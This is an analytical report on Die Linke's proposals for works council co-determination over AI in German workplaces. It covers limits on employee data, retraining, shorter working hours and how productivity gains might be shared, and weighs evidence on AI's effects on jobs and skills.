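A separate law on employee data could set limits that apply in every workplace. The labour and interior ministries drafted one in October 2024, but the governing coalition broke up the following month. In February 2026 the DGB was still calling for such a law. It wanted the law to generally prohibit employers from monitoring performance and behaviour, especially in secret or without a specific cause, and to stop them from using unlawfully processed data against staff. It also wanted to ban AI forecasts of individual employees' performance.

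The DGB would combine these limits with wider co-determination on data protection, much as the Left would with section 87a. Bitkom rejects the wider co-determination, arguing that EU law assigns supervision of data protection to a company's data protection officer and the public authorities, and that a second supervisor would lead to disputes over who is responsible. However, a data protection officer checks whether the company follows the law, while a works council can also negotiate over data that the company may lawfully collect but that its staff would rather keep private.

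## Will AI cost jobs and skills, and who should gain from higher productivity?

Limits on data do not determine how many people a company employs once AI does part of their work, or who benefits if the remaining employees produce more. The commission's majority left open whether new jobs would make up for lost ones. The Left argues that much depends on the balance of power in each company.

### Retraining staff or replacing them

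In the April 2024 motion that Sitte co-signed, Ferschl and colleagues argued that digital technology can make work more intense or give employees more freedom, and that the technology itself does not determine which happens. They quoted a study from the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, which is close to Die Linke. When tasks change, a company can train its staff for the new ones, or dismiss some of them and hire people who already have the skills. According to the study, the outcome depends not least on how far employees and their representatives take part in the change.

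Companies do have this choice, and hiring is often quicker than training. But even a strong works council cannot make every retraining plan succeed. Butollo, one of the Left's experts on the commission, considers it mostly unrealistic to retrain industrial workers whose jobs are at risk for the jobs that companies cannot fill (Butollo 2026, introduction to *Das knappe Gut Arbeit*).

Four of the motion's demands concern this choice. Each would replace a weaker right with compulsory co-determination.

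| Subject | The works council's rights today | What the Left wants |
|---|---|---|
| Securing jobs (section 92a) | It can make proposals, which the employer must discuss but can reject with reasons | It could take its proposals to a conciliation board |
| Restructuring (sections 111 and 112) | It can force a social plan, but the employer decides on the restructuring itself | A board could also rule on whether, when and how to restructure |
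| Staffing levels (section 92) | The employer informs and consults it | The employer needs its agreement or a board ruling |
| Training (sections 96 to 98) | It has a say in how training runs, and can insist on training in certain cases | It would have a binding say over all training |

The Left also wants more projects to count as restructuring, including outsourcing, rationalisation and larger investments. An expensive AI system that saves labour might fall under this wider definition even if it cannot monitor anyone, so the works council could gain a say over systems that the proposed section 87c would not cover.

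In May 2026 Ince and colleagues, without Sitte, repeated all four demands and extended the demand for securing jobs to decisions about production, investment and sites. They pointed to the household appliance maker BSH, where management could ignore the plans that works councils in Bretten and Nauen had drawn up for a low-priced product line and fuller use of the plants.

Under the Left's proposal, the works councils could have taken these plans to a conciliation board, whose chair might have had to decide whether a cheaper appliance would sell. The employers' objection that management alone is liable for such decisions is strongest here and weaker against a right to training, which leaves the company free to choose its products.

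### The training conciliation of 2021

The Works Council Modernisation Act gave both employers and works councils the right to ask a conciliation board to mediate when they cannot agree on training measures. Under section 96(1a), the board must try to bring about an agreement but cannot impose one, so an employer can still refuse to pay for a course.

Ferschl and colleagues claimed in 2024 that companies were not taking up this procedure. They gave no figures or source, and Ince and colleagues did not repeat the claim. It is plausible, because a works council gains little from a board that cannot impose a decision. But low use would not prove that the procedure has failed, since some employers may agree to training to avoid it and other companies may have no dispute. Boards form case by case inside companies, so only a survey of works councils and employers could test the claim.

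Stronger rights on training have wider support than the Left's other demands. The commission's majority wanted a general right of initiative. In January 2020, on behalf of the Greens, Müller-Gemmeke called for strong co-determination on training and a plan in each company showing who needs which new skills.

She was speaking in a debate on the Left motion *Arbeit in der Transformation zukunftsfest machen* (Ferschl, Ernst and colleagues, 2020). Sitte was not a named signatory. The motion called for a special short-time allowance, an idea from IG Metall, to support employees while they trained for new tasks. Employees would have a legal right to the training, and the works council could help decide whether and how it took place. Companies whose staff received short-time pay would have to rule out redundancies for at least a year. Since April 2024 Germany has had a related benefit, the Qualifizierungsgeld,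 which replaces part of the wage during training if a works agreement or collective agreement provides for it.

### Shorter working hours

The January 2020 motion also ties working time to digitalisation, though it does not mention AI. Ferschl and colleagues wanted to lower the legal maximum working week to 40 hours without raising the daily maximum. Krellmann, Ernst and colleagues (2018) had already made this demand in the motion *40 Stunden sind genug* ("40 hours are enough").

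The Left has proposed shorter working hours twice more since Sitte left parliament. Zerr, Achelwilm and colleagues (2025), in *Den Achtstundentag erhalten*, proposed cutting the weekly maximum from 48 to 40 hours and limiting the working day to an average of eight hours. Zerr, Gebel and colleagues (2026), in *Für eine Arbeitszeitpolitik, die zum Leben passt*, kept the 40-hour limit and proposed raising minimum annual leave from 24 to 30 working days. German law counts Saturdays as working days when calculating leave, so this means five weeks instead of four.

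The 2026 motion comes closest to an argument about sharing gains. Zerr and colleagues called shorter hours a central means of distributing productivity gains and time fairly. They did not mention AI and raised digitalisation only because it blurs the line between work and free time.

None of the motions from 2020, 2025 and 2026 specifies whether pay should stay the same when hours fall. For most people the question would hardly arise under a 40-hour weekly limit, because full-time employees work a little over 38 hours a week on average. The limit would curb long overtime, but someone with a 40-hour contract would work the same hours as before. In 2025, Zerr and colleagues described the limit as a first step.

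Pay matters much more if the normal working week itself gets shorter. About four fifths of full-time employees in Germany want a four-day week, but only about 8% would accept less pay for it, according to *Der Arbeit ein neues Maß geben* (2025), an article on the lessons of the 1980s campaign for a 35-hour week. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, reports that economists fear a four-day week with fewer total hours would harm productivity and competitiveness and worsen the shortage of skilled staff. Those closer to employees expect better health and more output per hour.

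The Left made its most precise proposal on pay in 2020. Ferschl and colleagues wanted wages to rise each year by the growth in output per worker plus the European Central Bank's inflation target, then just under 2%. This would keep the share of economic output going to employees as a whole roughly constant.

In a 2021 leaflet, Die Linke also called for a 5% tax on wealth above €1 million. It expected the tax to raise around €100 billion a year and wanted to spend part of the revenue on shorter working hours.

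### What a 10% gain could pay for

Suppose a department has ten employees who each work 40 hours a week, and each hour costs the company €30. Together they work 400 hours a week, which costs €12,000. If AI raises their output per hour by 10%, they can produce the same output in 400 ÷ 1.1, or about 364 hours, and the company can use the gain in several ways.

| What the company does | Jobs and hours | Weekly labour cost | Who gains at first |
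|---|---|---|---|
| Shortens the week at the same pay | Ten people at 36.4 hours | €12,000 | Employees, who each get 3.6 hours of free time |
| Shortens the week and cuts pay to match | Ten people at 36.4 hours | €10,909 | The company, while employees give up 9% of their pay for the free time |
| Cuts jobs | About 9.1 full-time jobs, 0.9 fewer | €10,909 | The company |
| Keeps the hours and sells 10% more | Ten people at 40 hours | €12,000 | The company, unless it raises pay or lowers prices |

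Suppose the AI costs €300 a week. If the company cuts jobs, it pays this out of the €1,091 it saves and keeps €791. The person who loses their job bears most of the loss, and unemployment insurance covers part of it. If the company shortens the week at the same pay, it saves nothing and has to find the €300 elsewhere.

The two sides could also split the gain. If the ten worked about 37.3 hours a week, they would produce 2.5% more than before. This would cover the cost of the AI if the company earned at least €300 from the extra output after its other costs.

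In *Arbeitszeitpolitik und sozial-ökologische Transformation*, a talk at the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, Mohr (2020) quoted IG Metall's slogan for cutting hours rather than jobs, "dismiss hours instead of dismissing people". A 40-hour legal limit would not make companies do this, because all four options comply with it. Under current law, the works council can propose the shorter week to save jobs, but the company can refuse.

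Under the Left's plans, the works council could take the proposal to a conciliation board, but the board probably could not guarantee the same pay. The Works Constitution Act generally reserves pay for collective agreements where unions and employers usually settle it that way. To get the most favourable option, employees would therefore still need a union strong enough to negotiate it.

### Are there gains to share?

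The Left is unsure how large the productivity gains are. In the March 2026 motion, in which Sitte had no part, Lemke and colleagues called the promised gains doubtful and spoke of a speculative bubble in computing capacity. But they also wrote that AI supports or replaces more and more work, that many companies are cutting jobs as a result, and that artists and writers are losing commissions.

If the gains are small, there is little to distribute. In the example, a gain of 2% would save labour worth €235 a week, less than the €300 the AI costs. The company needs a gain of about 2.6% to break even, and a shorter week at the same pay would then come entirely out of its profits.

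Both claims can be true, however, because companies may cut jobs in the hope of savings they never achieve. In the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's podcast episode _Wie profitieren Arbeitnehmer*innen von KI_ (2025), Butollo gave the example of the payment company Klarna, which announced that AI was replacing 700 jobs but had to hire some people again a year later. He also thought companies blamed AI for cuts with other causes. When Amazon planned to cut 14,000 jobs, its chief executive denied that AI was the reason.

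Giving workers a binding say on jobs would help in such cases, since it could stop a company from dismissing people too early. But that is a different argument from the one for sharing gains, and it does not explain how a company could afford shorter hours.

Butollo doubts that large gains are coming soon. In *Der Technologiewettlauf um Künstliche Intelligenz und seine Pathologien* (Butollo 2025) he criticised experiments that measure how much faster people complete a given task with AI. These experiments leave out the cost of introducing the system and the changes in the work itself. He found that marketing clients know agencies use AI and now expect more from them, so the agencies produce more instead of finishing earlier.

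He also cited a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which only 5% of AI pilot projects in the United States saved a notable amount of labour. That result is a weak guide to the end of 2026, because AI systems have improved greatly since then. His point about rising expectations does not depend on AI being weak, and better AI could strengthen it.

### Could labour become scarce?

Butollo's book takes this argument much further. He holds that automation has always come with forces that create new work, which he calls rebound effects:

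- **Complexity:** Companies offer more varied and complicated products, with longer supply chains.
- **Work on automation:** People have to build, introduce and maintain the technology and prepare its data.
- **Care and social needs:** Care work grows, and so does the work of cutting carbon emissions.

Germany's workforce is also ageing. Butollo expects it to shrink by several million people, making permanent labour shortages more likely than mass unemployment. Employees would then have more bargaining power, but many would also be overworked. He points out that Germany lacks about 80,000 lorry drivers, although forecasters have long expected driverless lorries to replace them. Another study he cites found that employment had grown by 6% in occupations once considered at high risk of automation.

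This weakens the case for fearing job losses, but it leaves much of the Left's programme intact. In *Automation, labour shortages and social conflict* (Butollo 2026), slides for a March conference, he advised works councils to approve digital projects only with an agreement that reduces the burden of work. He also wanted to revive demands for shorter hours. Employees would then gain a lighter workload that they can verify, and a works council can negotiate this even if the company's profits do not rise.

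Employers can also argue that when there are too few nurses and drivers, cutting everyone's hours makes the shortage worse, at least at first. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has argued that a four-day week cannot sustain Germany's prosperity. Butollo would answer by moving labour from work of doubtful use to care and other essential services. That would take far more than stronger works councils, which can only influence their own companies.

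The Wirtschaftsrat, a business association close to the CDU, disagrees with Butollo about the future of work. In *Künstliche Intelligenz, digitale Wertschöpfung und die Zukunft der Lohnarbeit*, it expects AI agents to automate whole chains of tasks and considerably reduce the hours that companies need for the same output. It thinks employment will hold up only if demand and companies grow enough to compensate. This puts it closer to the Left's March motion on the threat to jobs than Butollo, the party's former expert, is. It relies on growth rather than the co-determination favoured by the Left, but the two could be combined if companies can sell the extra output.

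### The evidence on jobs and output

The German totals show no collapse in work. According to Butollo, the number of jobs reached a record in 2024, even though industry had been losing more than 10,000 a month since the start of that year. The Left's figures on working time are less consistent. Zerr and colleagues wrote in 2026 that employees had worked about 54.9 billion hours in 2024, the most since reunification. In 2025 they had put the total for everyone in work at over 61 billion hours and said it had fallen in 2024. Output per hour has fallen slightly since 2022.

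National totals cannot isolate the effect of AI, and they may hide losses in particular occupations. They also come from a time when AI agents were much weaker. Butollo's research project on generative AI studied journalism, programming, marketing and personnel management. It found some automation in all four, but more cases of people using AI to do things they had not done before. Newspapers, for instance, now let readers chat with their articles.

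Evidence from the United States suggests that AI affects young people's jobs first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used payroll records to compare jobs more and less exposed to AI. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, even after accounting for company-wide shocks. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

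Butollo blamed the shortage of entry-level jobs on the weak economy. A general downturn does not easily explain why occupations exposed to AI fare worse than others, although some of them, such as software development, may have had other problems.

The gap between younger and older workers is a problem for the Left's demands, because protection against dismissal helps people who already have jobs but not beginners whom companies no longer hire. A binding say over staffing levels and training would be more useful, since the works council could press for apprenticeships and entry-level posts. But current employees elect the council, so it may well put their jobs first.

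### Can AI make people less skilled?

AI can also weaken skills that people already have. In a 2025 study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked at four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI in some colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, 1,443 in total. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

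The doctors were experienced, so they had already learned to work without AI. But the study was observational, so changes in workload or patient mix may explain part of the fall. It also covered only one visual task over a short period, so it cannot show that office workers lose skills in the same way.

The works council can currently insist on training only when there is a visible gap between the job and people's skills. This right is poorly suited to skills that decline through constant use of AI, because nobody may notice the decline until the system fails or makes a mistake that an employee should have caught. The Left demands a right covering all training, which would let the works council ask for regular practice without AI before that happens.
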